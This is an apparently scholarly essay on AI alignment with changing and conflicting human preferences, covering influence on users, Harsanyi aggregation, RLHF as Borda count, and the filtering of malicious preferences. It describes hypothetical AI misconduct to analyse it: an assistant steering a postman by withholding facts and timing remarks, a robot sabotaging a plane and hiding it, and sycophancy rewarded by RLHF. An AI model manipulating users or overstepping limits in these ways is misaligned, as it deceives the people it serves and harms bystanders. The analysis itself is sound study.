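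| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | The designer must decide which self is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Stays | Often allows nothing |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the first of these aims. RLHF is close to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which gives the model an incentive to win them over with flattery. Carroll and colleagues classify Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as privileged reward, along with methods that correct for people's biases.

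Most of the aims leave the postman in his village, which may seem right. But if the same numbers described a man who avoids everyone because he is depressed, and the influence were a course of therapy, the same aims would leave him ill. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Another story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable, so the model alone can't always show which influence is legitimate.

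An assistant that honours a person's original wishes can also change that person in ways they come to dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. The assistant encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but dislikes the life. If the assistant still goes by his original wishes, it will keep encouraging him however miserable he gets.

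Carroll and colleagues proposed the last aim in the table, ParetoUD. It allows an action only if the present self and every self the person could become consider it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Moving to Spain fails because the present self scores it at 2, compared with 5 for staying. A fortnight's holiday there might pass if it raised the value of village life from 5 to 6 for the present self and from 3 to 4 for the changed one. But when the possible selves disagree sharply, the system can do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such cases it may be worth asking whether to build the system.

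Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight aims either tend to cause unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each aim can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The examples also assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, so a real system would face these problems and others. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help their changing friends in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

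### Limits on how a system changes people

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will influence people and propose rules for how they do it. Their system tries to improve a person's well-being, but must also meet five requirements:

- It should not increase conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person should endorse the course of events when they look back on it.
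- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Factual errors that affect the person's preferences should not get worse.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The second requirement has a simple mathematical form. If τ is the course of events and θ_T stands for the person's preferences at the end, which Kanwal and Tran track separately from beliefs, then

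D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how far the person would rather events had gone differently, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designer will accept.

The third requirement needs a baseline. A company could estimate one by giving a random group of users a version of its assistant that doesn't personalise its advice, then comparing how they change with how other users change. For an assistant that teaches, Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison might be a human tutor.

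Kanwal and Tran describe this requirement as a limit on how fast someone's values shift, but their formula is stricter and limits how far someone can be from the baseline at any time. Going from values of 5 and 2 to 3 and 9 is a shift of 2 + 7 = 9 points, so with a limit of 1 point, the postman could never make this change, even over twenty years. They also limit the total distance from the baseline, added up over time, so even a small change would eventually exceed this limit if it lasted. If the baseline were no teaching at all, a good teacher would soon break both limits.

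*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch with no experiments, and it leaves designers to choose the measures and limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that using no intervention as the baseline for comparison works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Someone who has adapted to deprivation may need more change than the limits allow.

### When being glad afterwards isn't enough

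Suppose the assistant succeeds with the postman. It brought up Spain whenever he was lonely and didn't mention the bar's debts, which he never asked about. Two years later he is working behind the bar, values his new life at 9 and is delighted that he came. He easily meets the requirement that he look back with approval, because the assistant has changed the preferences he judges by.

Kanwal and Tran's other requirements help only partly. His beliefs about the bar are no less accurate than when he started, so the assistant hasn't broken the rule about factual errors. The limit on influence might have stopped the assistant, but would also have stopped an honest friend who changed his mind to the same extent. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant finds that it can satisfy her more by soothing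 her worries about her health. She ends up truly content with eating badly, which would have horrified her when she made the request.

Economists have encountered this problem in "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing healthy meals first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people would later judge, on careful reflection, that it made them better off. But L. A. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes people's values. In Pettigrew's example, a government nudges a man who prefers to stay childless into adopting a child. He becomes devoted to the child and is glad of the nudge.

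Pettigrew shows that asking someone what he prefers both before and after his preferences change doesn't solve the problem. His example is a man who values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120. If the man adopts a child, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after, but adopting would leave him with a life he values at only 12, when he could have kept one he valued at 120.

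Pettigrew's own test uses the weighted averages, both before and after the nudge. If the present self has three-quarters of the weight, adoption scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 for the second man and staying childless scores 120, so the nudge is wrong. For the first man, who values parenthood at 8 now and would value it at 128 afterwards, adoption scores 38 and staying childless scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that the government could legitimately nudge the first man, although he had introduced the case as one where a nudge seemed plainly wrong.

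A manipulative assistant could exploit this. With three-quarters of the weight on the postman's present self, Spain scores 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 = 3.75, and the village wins with 5. But if the assistant could make his later self value Spain at more than 14, Spain would win. The better the assistant is at changing people, the more easily it can justify doing so. To prevent this, the later self's enthusiasm should not be counted if the assistant produced it by means the present self would reject.

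Pettigrew argues that a government shouldn't settle the aims of someone who hasn't yet decided how much weight to give each self, even if that person would approve afterwards. He mainly worries about letting such a powerful body shape what people want. He suggests that the same concern may apply to any actor with great power over someone's life, which could include a company whose assistant advises millions of people every day.

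Looking back is still useful, because regret is good evidence that something went wrong. Approval is much weaker evidence, but a system can make it stronger by explaining how the change happened. The postman should hear about the debts and the carefully timed remarks before anyone asks whether he is glad he moved. The assistant should also have asked him at the start whether he wanted help keeping an open mind about Spain, and what kind of persuasion he would accept. If someone agrees to hear the case for moving, also hears the case against it, and is still glad two years after the move, he can probably call the change his own.

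Asking in advance can fail in the opposite way when deprivation has shaped someone's preferences. A woman who has spent thirty years deferring to her husband may tell her assistant that university isn't for people like her and that she doesn't want to discuss it. The assistant can mention once that the local college has free places and a course that would fit around her day, and offer to arrange a visit, but it shouldn't wear her down with arguments. If Elster is right, her preference may change when the option becomes real, though after thirty years one visit may not be enough. If she visits, thinks it over and still prefers to stay at home, the assistant should accept her answer.

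## Combining the preferences of many people

An assistant that knows exactly what its owner wants can still harm other people. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a robot called Robbie that considers only the preferences of its owner, Harriet. She has forgotten her twentieth anniversary dinner and agreed to meet a secretary-general that evening. Before she realises the two clash, Robbie saves the dinner by arranging a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane.

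A considerate Harriet would object to this, so a robot that served her preferences wouldn't do it. If she is indifferent to other people, nothing in Robbie's objective protects the passengers, or the strangers whose bank accounts it could empty for her. Russell doubts that the law could protect them. If Harriet had to pay for any damage, as dog owners do when their dogs bite, Robbie would have a reason to hide what it did. It could also behave badly within the law, by jumping queues or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, because they understand the principle behind a rule or can't think of a way round it. Russell expects a capable machine to keep finding new loopholes.

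Giving everyone in the world equal weight causes the opposite problem. In another of Russell's scenes, Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, and Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, then leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot. Russell suggests letting Robbie keep some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid for it, or having society compensate her when it wants Robbie's help. Both arrangements require a way to weigh Harriet's preferences against other people's.

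### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace it to two papers. The first, from 1953, sketches in a few lines what economists now call the impartial observer theorem. The second, from 1955, adds the aggregation theorem, which concerns a group of people and whoever chooses on their behalf, such as a government or a machine. It needs four assumptions:

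- Each person's preferences among gambles obey the conditions for maximising expected utility.
- The chooser's preferences obey them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the chooser.
- Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

Harsanyi proved that the chooser must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The constant *b* does not affect the ranking. If the chooser also favours anything that is better for someone and worse for nobody, all the weights can be positive.

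The proof starts with the third assumption, by which two gambles are equally good for the group if every person's expected utility is the same for both. The group's score for a gamble therefore depends only on the individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each person's expected utility is halfway between their expected utilities for the two gambles, and by the second assumption the group's score is also halfway between its two scores. The same reasoning works for a biased coin. The group's score must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a constant.

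An example shows what goes wrong with other rules. Suppose a machine scores each outcome by the utility of whoever does worse. One outcome gives Ann 1 and Bill 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bill 1, so both score 0. If the machine obeys expected utility, a coin toss between them must also score 0. Ann and Bill each expect 0.5 from the toss, so they are indifferent between it and a certain 0.5 each. But the machine scores the certain outcome at 0.5 and the toss at 0, which breaks the third assumption.

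The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption in 1967. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally. Most people would rather toss a coin than give it to Ann. But a chooser who follows expected utility theory, and thinks it equally good for either patient to get the kidney, must regard the toss as no better than giving it to Ann. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome. A designer who accepts this has to include fairness in the description of outcomes, because adding up people's utilities won't otherwise account for it.

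Harsanyi acknowledged in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) that his assumptions don't determine how much weight each person's utility gets in the sum. He thought an impartial chooser should weight everyone equally. But equal weights have no meaning until people's utilities are on a common scale, since doubling every number in Ann's utility function doubles her influence on the sum without changing her preferences.

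### Why the sum may not be utilitarian

Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that anyone should maximise total well-being, as utilitarians want to do. The utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences among gambles and may not measure how well those people's lives are going.

Suppose we could measure well-being directly. One policy gives Ann 100 units and Bill none, and another gives them 36 each. Both are cautious, and their choices among gambles fit a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. Either would take a certain 36 over an even chance of 100 or nothing, because the certain 36 has a utility of 6 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is 10 + 0 = 10 for the first policy and 6 + 6 = 12 for the second. A machine that maximised this sum would choose the second policy, although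 total well-being is 100 under the first and 72 under the second.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this the "standard objection". Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond by strengthening the theorem's assumptions enough to give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning. Broome and Mathias Risse instead make a point about expected utility theory itself. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this point, but does not think it settles the matter in Harsanyi's favour.

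Sen's objection is weaker against Russell than against a utilitarian philosopher, because Russell's first principle concerns preferences. A machine could add up the square roots and still serve people's preferences, but its makers couldn't defend the result by claiming that it produced the most well-being.

### When people disagree about the facts

The assumption that everyone shares the same beliefs is easy to miss, and Russell points out that it isn't true even of siblings. In his example, Robbie is looking after Alice, who wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, and her brother Bob, who wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Robbie can please them both by announcing that they will go to the cinema if it rains and to the beach if it doesn't.

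Suppose each child gets a utility of 1 from their own choice of outing and 0 from the other's, and that Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9 and Bob at 0.1. Tossing a coin would give each an expected utility of 0.5. Robbie's plan gives each 0.9 by their own estimate of the chance of rain, so both prefer it.

Russell, in *Provably Beneficial AI*, credits the general result to his work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai. If people disagree about the facts, a plan that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, by that person's own beliefs, will shift weight towards those whose predictions come true. Each person's new weight is proportional to

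starting weight × probability they gave to what happened

If the children start with equal weights and it rains, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. If they make the same predictions for a second day and it rains again, her weight becomes 81 times his.

Both children agree to this in advance because each expects to be right. But their expected utilities add up to 1.8, while the outing can never give them more than 1 in total, so at least one of them is mistaken about how good the plan is. Economists call this spurious unanimity. It is a poor reason to let the loser's influence shrink, especially on questions unrelated to the forecast, such as what to have for lunch. A sensible robot would show both children the forecast before asking them to agree to anything. If they still disagreed about the weather, it could let the weather settle the outing and leave their weights unchanged for everything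 else.

### Imagining an equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's 1953 argument offers a reason for equal weights. An observer judges a society by imagining an equal chance of being each person in it. The observer would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and so has to rank pairs of a person and a life, such as being a clarinettist with a clarinettist's love of music. If the observer obeys expected utility, the value of a society is the average of everyone's utilities:

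W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

For a fixed number of people, the average and the sum rank outcomes the same way. In *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, Mongin (2001) criticises the argument's premises and sees the argument as reviving a long tradition that makes impartiality the mark of moral judgement.

Different observers may rank the pairs differently. Harsanyi thought that they would agree once they had allowed for everything that shapes people's tastes. Broome denied this in *A Cause of Preference Is Not an Object of Preference* (1993). Suppose a musician and an accountant each compare being a poor but devoted clarinettist with being a rich and contented lawyer. The musician prefers the clarinettist's life because of her own upbringing. We can add the clarinettist's upbringing to the description of that life, but the musician's upbringing will still affect how she ranks it.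 If Broome is right, two impartial observers can calculate different averages, and a machine has to use one observer's average.

John Rawls objected to the gamble itself in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Suppose one society gives nine people 10 each and a tenth person nothing, and another gives all ten people 8. Harsanyi's observer prefers the first, which averages 9. Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it would have no grounds for treating every place as equally likely. He thought they would refuse to gamble with their whole lives and would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible.

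Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who always guarded against the worst outcome would live absurdly. They would turn down a wonderful job in Chicago for a dreary one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. This is a good argument against using Rawls's rule for everyday decisions, which Rawls did not intend, but it doesn't answer his complaint that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person. The traveller who risks the flight is the same person who gets the job if the plane lands, but the tenth person in the first society gets nothing from the other nine's good fortune.

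### Comparing one person's gain with another's loss

Harsanyi's sum requires a kind of interpersonal comparison, which is judging whether one person gains more from an outcome than another loses. It doesn't require judging who is happier overall. Rawls's rule does, because someone has to identify the worst-off person.

Russell quotes two economists who thought it impossible to compare the strength of different people's preferences. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another without anyone being able to tell. Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, held that such comparisons have no meaning. To illustrate the difficulty, Russell supposes that Alice might value a pinprick at −1 and a lollipop at 1, or a pinprick at −1,000 and a lollipop at 1,000. In either case, she would give up one lollipop, but no more, to avoid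 one pinprick.

He is less pessimistic than they were. If Alice and Bob smile in the same way at a lollipop and their brains respond alike, he thinks it odd to insist that one of them enjoys it a million times more. People also have roughly equal amounts of time, so a machine could compare lollipops and pinpricks with five extra minutes in an airport departure lounge. He would have machines start with broad estimates of each person's scale and refine them. Ng also defends comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. If that increase counts as one unit for everyone, the units can be added across people, although those who notice finer differences get more weight.

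The choice of scale can decide the outcome. Suppose Ann and Bill are choosing what to do together one evening. Ann gives a concert 10, a film 1 and staying at home 0 on her scale. Bill gives the concert 0, the film 10 and staying at home 8 on his. Ann would wait 90 minutes to get her favourite instead of her least favourite, and Bill would wait 30.

| How the machine scales their utilities | Concert | Film | Home | Choice |
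|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's best option scores 1 and worst scores 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 | Film |
| Each person's scores add up to 1 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.44 | Concert |
| Minutes each person would wait | 90 | 39 | 24 | Concert |

Each rule has a weakness. Bill may be willing to wait only 30 minutes because he has a baby at home, not because he cares less. The rule that sets everyone's best option at 1 treats a person who hardly minds as if they cared as much as anyone. Its result can also change when an option that nobody wants is added. Suppose someone adds an opera. Bill prefers the concert to the opera by as much as he prefers the film to the concert, and Ann likes the opera no better than staying at home. The concert then rises from 0 to 0.5 on Bill's scale, and its total of 1.5 now beats the film's 1.1.

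Even with a perfect scale, the sum might be the wrong thing to maximise. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", who gets far more out of everything than other people do. If each extra pound is worth 100 to the monster and 1 to anyone else, a machine that maximises the sum will give the monster everybody's money. Russell doesn't think we can dismiss the monster as imaginary, because people are already utility monsters compared with rats and bacteria, whose preferences we mostly ignore. Setting everyone's best option at 1 and worst at 0 would rule monsters out, but it would also give the same weight to a man in agony and a man with a slight headache.

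In practice, a machine is more likely to encounter someone who exaggerates. If an assistant sets an office thermostat by how much discomfort people report, a worker who reports agony at 19 degrees will control the temperature. The assistant could compare his report with his behaviour, for example by checking whether he has ever put on a jumper.

### RLHF as an election

RLHF combines people's preferences, even though the engineers who use it to train a chatbot rarely decide how much weight each person should get. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would gain 1 point from answer P compared with answer Q, and the other 40 per cent would lose 5. On average, P is worse by 1.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4). The reward model may still rank P higher, depending on how people choose between the answers.

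| How people choose | P's share of comparisons | Answer with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Without error | 60% | P |
| Logistic model, β = 1 | 44% | Q |
| Logistic model, β = 2 | 53% | P |

With β at 1, people in the majority pick P only 73 per cent of the time, because they only slightly prefer it. People in the minority almost never pick it. P therefore wins 0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.441 of all comparisons. The majority's slips are evidence that its preference is weak. More careful raters, who have a higher β, make fewer slips, so P wins most comparisons again once β passes about 1.6, even though it is the worse answer.

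Noise gives only limited protection. If the minority lost 50 instead of 5, the average would fall from −1.4 to −19.4, but P's share with β at 1 would hardly change, because the minority already rejects it almost every time. If the majority gained 2 instead of 1, P would win 53 per cent of comparisons but still be worse by 0.8 on average. The logistic model also makes an interpersonal comparison by using the same β for everyone, which treats a person who chooses more consistently as if they cared more.

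Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how reward models learn from data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model can't see, such as who is choosing. They proved that if every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. Borda count is an old voting rule, so RLHF in effect uses that rule to combine people's preferences.

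Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American universities. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students on low incomes. They lose little by seeing this information, while a poorer student who misses it may never learn how to afford a degree. RLHF still trains the chatbot to mention the grants less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer and the pattern isn't too unusual. Fitting a model by least squares to people's scores for each answer would recover the average even without this condition, provided the scores were honest and on a common scale. Comparisons alone can't guarantee this, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn against simply giving strong preferences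 more weight, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Borda count also rewards dishonesty, because someone who wants a particular answer to win can mark its closest rival as worse than every other answer, however good that rival is. Even a rater who follows instructions faithfully may not be stating a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers treat judgements about one standard, such as whether an answer is harmless, as if they showed what people prefer all things considered.

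### How much average utility can go missing

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how badly these methods can do. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 can achieve as little as half the best possible average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the logistic model.

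Some loss is unavoidable, even with unlimited data. Suppose β is 5 and there are 100 possible answers. One of them is worth 1 to a fifth of people and nothing to the rest. The other 99 are worth 0.1 each to the remaining four-fifths and nothing to that fifth. The special answer is worth 0.2 on average and each of the others 0.08. But the special answer wins about half of its comparisons, like every other answer, because its few supporters nearly always choose it and its many opponents only slightly prefer the alternatives. If each person makes a single comparison, the special answer can't be identified from the data, so no method can do better than picking an answer at random.

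From a case like this, Gölz and colleagues derive a limit that no method can beat when there are many answers and one comparison per person:

lowest possible distortion = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

They also prove that Borda count's distortion is never more than the square of this number.

| β | How often someone picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper limit for Borda count |
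|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF matches Borda count only if training can move the chatbot any distance from the original model. In practice, engineers keep the trained model close to the original, and Gölz and colleagues show that this can make the loss far worse. In an example that fits the pattern of their proof, 97 out of every 100 people value answer C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other three value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. On average, A is worth 0.194 and B only 0.03. With β at 5, A would beat B in 71 per cent of direct comparisons.

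Suppose almost all the comparisons in the data are between C and either A or B. B beats C 3.6 per cent of the time, because of its three supporters, and A beats C 3.2 per cent of the time. Averaging over everyone therefore leads the reward model to score B above A. If the original chatbot hardly ever gives answer C and training has to keep it close to its original behaviour, RLHF will push it towards B, which 97 people in 100 find worthless. In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

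An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons, without scoring the answers. In the example, it would choose A. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit in the table's third column, whichever pairs people compare and however close the model must stay to the original.

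These are worst cases, and they don't show how much utility ordinary chatbots lose. The guarantee also covers only the average. If people choose without error between P and Q, Nash learning picks P, just as RLHF does.

### Separate models for different people

If the chatbot knew which people would lose 5 from answer P, it could give them Q and give everyone else P. This would raise the average by 0.6 compared with giving everyone Q, and nobody would be worse off. Russell's proposal to model each person separately would allow this. In his reply to Gardels, he adds that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would respect differences between cultures automatically, because a choice that affects only Chinese people would depend only on their preferences.

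Learning a model of each person from scratch would take a lot of data, so Russell expects machines to share what they learn. A robot new to a Green Party household in Berkeley can start by assuming that the family is more likely than average to be vegetarian, and revise that assumption if they turn out to eat meat.

Dividing people into groups takes less data than modelling individuals, but people belong to several groups at once. With ten overlapping groups there can be 1,024 combinations, many with hardly anyone in them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, propose an algorithm that keeps a mixture of answers for each group rather than for each combination. It blends the mixtures for all the groups a user belongs to, then updates them from that user's comparison of answers. They prove that every group gets the same guarantee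 that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed mixture that the group could have had.

A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per respondent for training. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning its best fixed mixture would have been worth 28 per cent more to it. The new method reduced this to 1.08. A group that makes up 1 per cent of users still needs ten times as many respondents in total as one that makes up 10 per cent to get equally precise results.

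The designer has to name the groups in advance, and the system has to know who belongs to each. A student may not want to tell a chatbot that her family is poor, and a chatbot that guesses may guess wrong or offend people. The chatbot could instead mention the grants to everybody in one sentence and offer more detail, which would barely inconvenience well-off students.

Separate models of each person don't help when people must share one outcome, such as the temperature of an office. They can also make the problem of the loyal robot worse. Even a perfect model of Harriet's wishes leaves out what the passengers on the delayed plane want, because they aren't her assistant's users. Personalisation suits choices that affect only the person making them. For other choices, the system has to count everyone affected, and someone has to defend the weight each person gets.

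### Signs that averaging has hidden a minority

A vote of 60 to 40 can mean that everyone is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree. Asking the same people again helps distinguish the two. If everyone picks P at random with a probability of 0.6, they will repeat their first answer only 52 per cent of the time, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If they belong to two groups with settled preferences, nearly all of them will repeat their first answer. Developers can run this test only if they record which answers came from the same person, which they can do without storing names. Gölz and colleagues note that several comparisons from each person might also reveal the kind of special answer that single comparisons can't.

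Ratings can reveal a minority view that doesn't show up in votes. If P wins most comparisons but has a lower average rating than Q, some people probably dislike P a great deal. Ratings that cluster at both ends of the scale also suggest this. Another warning sign is a ranking that changes when people compare the same answers in different pairings. For example, the ranking of A and B would change if raters saw fewer comparisons with C.

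Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a way to detect disagreement without knowing who disagrees. Their reward models estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. From these ranges they calculate r², the share of the variation in utility that depends on the answer and not on hidden context. They tested the method on Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. One version of their model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for harmlessness, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels.

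The ranges can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data did so 25.1 per cent of the time. Another version of their model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13.4 per cent of the time and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. But scoring answers this way favours whatever nobody strongly dislikes, so the system might remove information about the grants if well-off students found it annoying enough.

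None of these checks can detect who is missing from the data. If no poor students use the admissions chatbot, its raters may agree almost perfectly that it should leave the grants out, and r² will be very high. The developers need to compare their raters with the people the chatbot is for, and ask some of the missing people what they prefer.

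## Malicious, envious and intrusive preferences

A machine can add up people's preferences fairly and still get a total that favours cruelty, if some of those preferences are cruel. Suppose a landlord hates his tenant and enjoys the thought of her sitting in a cold flat. He has had years to think about it and has no wish to feel differently, so a system that sets aside only the preferences people disown will still count his.

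### How dislike enters the sum

*Human Compatible* contains a simple model of preferences about other people. Each person has some well-being of their own, which covers things like shelter, warmth and safety, and also cares to some degree about someone else's. For two people, Alice and Bob,

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + *a* × Bob's well-being

Bob's utility = Bob's well-being + *b* × Alice's well-being

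Alice's caring coefficient, *a*, is positive if she is kind to Bob, zero if she is indifferent to him and negative if she wishes him ill. Russell calls the last case "negative altruism" and distinguishes it from greed. A greedy Alice takes Bob's slice of pie because she wants to eat it, but a malicious Alice is glad he has less even if she gets none of it.

Suppose *a* is −2 and *b* is 0, and a machine has to choose between leaving Bob alone and hurting him.

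| Outcome | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total | Total with *a* set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is left alone | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Bob is hurt | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The plain sum favours hurting Bob, although Alice's own life is no better for it. If the machine ignores her malice, the ranking reverses.

Adding the two equations shows why. Bob's well-being counts once in his own utility and *a* times in Alice's, so its weight in the total is 1 + *a*. When *a* is −2, the weight is −1, and every point of well-being he loses raises the total by one. When Alice's dislike is milder, with *a* at −0.5, his well-being still counts in his favour, but half as much as it would if she were indifferent to him.

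A coefficient of −2 is extreme, and some utilitarians think such cases hardly matter. The philosopher R. M. Hare, in *Ethical Theory and Utilitarianism*, defends utilitarianism mainly by keeping very unusual cases out of the argument. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that many people with a mild dislike can have the same effect as one person with a strong one. If a hundred neighbours each have a coefficient of −0.02 for Bob, his weight is 1 − 100 × 0.02 = −1, as before. Chang also argues that discounting malice isn't enough. If the machine counted malice at a tenth of its strength, a thousand such neighbours would produce the same result.

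### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem supports adding up people's utilities, but in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) he leaves some preferences out of the sum. He first replaces people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state to choose. He accepts that malice could remain after this correction, so he also excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

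Harsanyi excludes malicious preferences because, in his view, utilitarians owe other people help out of goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards Alice can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob out of spite. Alice still belongs to the moral community, but the part of her that hates Bob has no claim to be considered. This is a good reason for a machine whose whole purpose is to help people. Russell accepts it for sadism and malice, and thinks designers may cautiously give such preferences less weight.

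Harsanyi had no precise test for which preferences to exclude. He mentions that the philosopher Leonard Nelson wanted to disregard all illegitimate interests but gave no clear criterion for them. Harsanyi says that a satisfactory theory of which interests are illegitimate would be a major step forward.

The exclusion is also compatible with another of Harsanyi's principles, preference autonomy, by which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. A machine can accept that Bob's misery would be good for Alice by her own standards and still give that benefit no weight in deciding what to do, because the exclusion concerns only what others owe her. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, does call the theory internally inconsistent, but because Harsanyi sets aside rash and overexcited choices. That objection is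 harder to answer, since correcting a rash choice changes the judgement of what is good for the person who made it.

Excluding malicious preferences conflicts more clearly with the idea that a machine should follow unanimous preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other equally, each with a coefficient of −2 on the other's well-being. If both have a well-being of 5, each has a utility of 5 − 10 = −5, but if both have a well-being of 1, each has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1. Both would therefore rather be miserable together than thrive together. A machine that ignores malice will choose the outcome that both like less, which violates the condition that makes every weight in Harsanyi's theorem positive. Harsanyi could apply the condition only to preferences with the malice removed, but then the theorem would no longer be about what people actually want. Still, it would be odd to think that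 a well-wisher should make them both miserable.

### Laundering preferences

In *Laundering Preferences*, the political theorist Robert Goodin (1986) distinguishes two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing nasty results. An output filter removes certain options, as legal rights usually do, while an input filter excludes certain preferences from consideration.

The landlord's assistant could use either kind of filter. An output filter might forbid it to cut off the tenant's heating. But suppose the boiler breaks down and two engineers charge the same price, but one can come today and the other on Friday. Both options are allowed, so the assistant will choose Friday because the landlord enjoys the thought of a cold tenant. An input filter prevents this. Goodin also argues that counting a wish to degrade someone is itself disrespectful to them, even if a rule later blocks the result.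 He would keep output filters as a backup, which makes sense for a machine that may fail to recognise malice.

He looks for grounds for laundering that don't depend on outside moral standards. Some apply only to preferences that people would themselves reject, either because a choice misrepresents what they want or because they wish they wanted something else. These grounds don't justify laundering the preferences of a landlord who is well informed and content with his hatred.

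Goodin also suggests that people could agree to have their own meddlesome preferences ignored in return for protection from everyone else's. This agreement is attractive to anyone who might become a target, but offers less to a secure majority that expects never to need the protection.

Goodin's most ingenious argument is that a sadist's own desires imply a preference for public policy that respects human dignity. Kicking a man satisfies a sadist more than kicking a dog because society recognises the man's greater dignity. On this view, a machine that protects the sadist's victims serves his deeper preference. The argument is too weak, because the sadist would be best served by a society that respected everybody's dignity but let him violate it, and a landlord who likes his tenant to be cold may never think about dignity. Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill, which Goodin also uses, is more convincing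 because it doesn't need the malicious person to agree.

People sometimes launder their own preferences when they make decisions together. Goodin cites anthropologists who studied Thai village meetings about public works. Villagers' votes often differed from what they had said they would do, and concern for the community became more important as the discussion went on. A system that sets rules for a block of flats could similarly ask residents to explain their preferences in writing for their neighbours to read. This won't help if the neighbours share a resident's prejudice.

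### Counting some people twice

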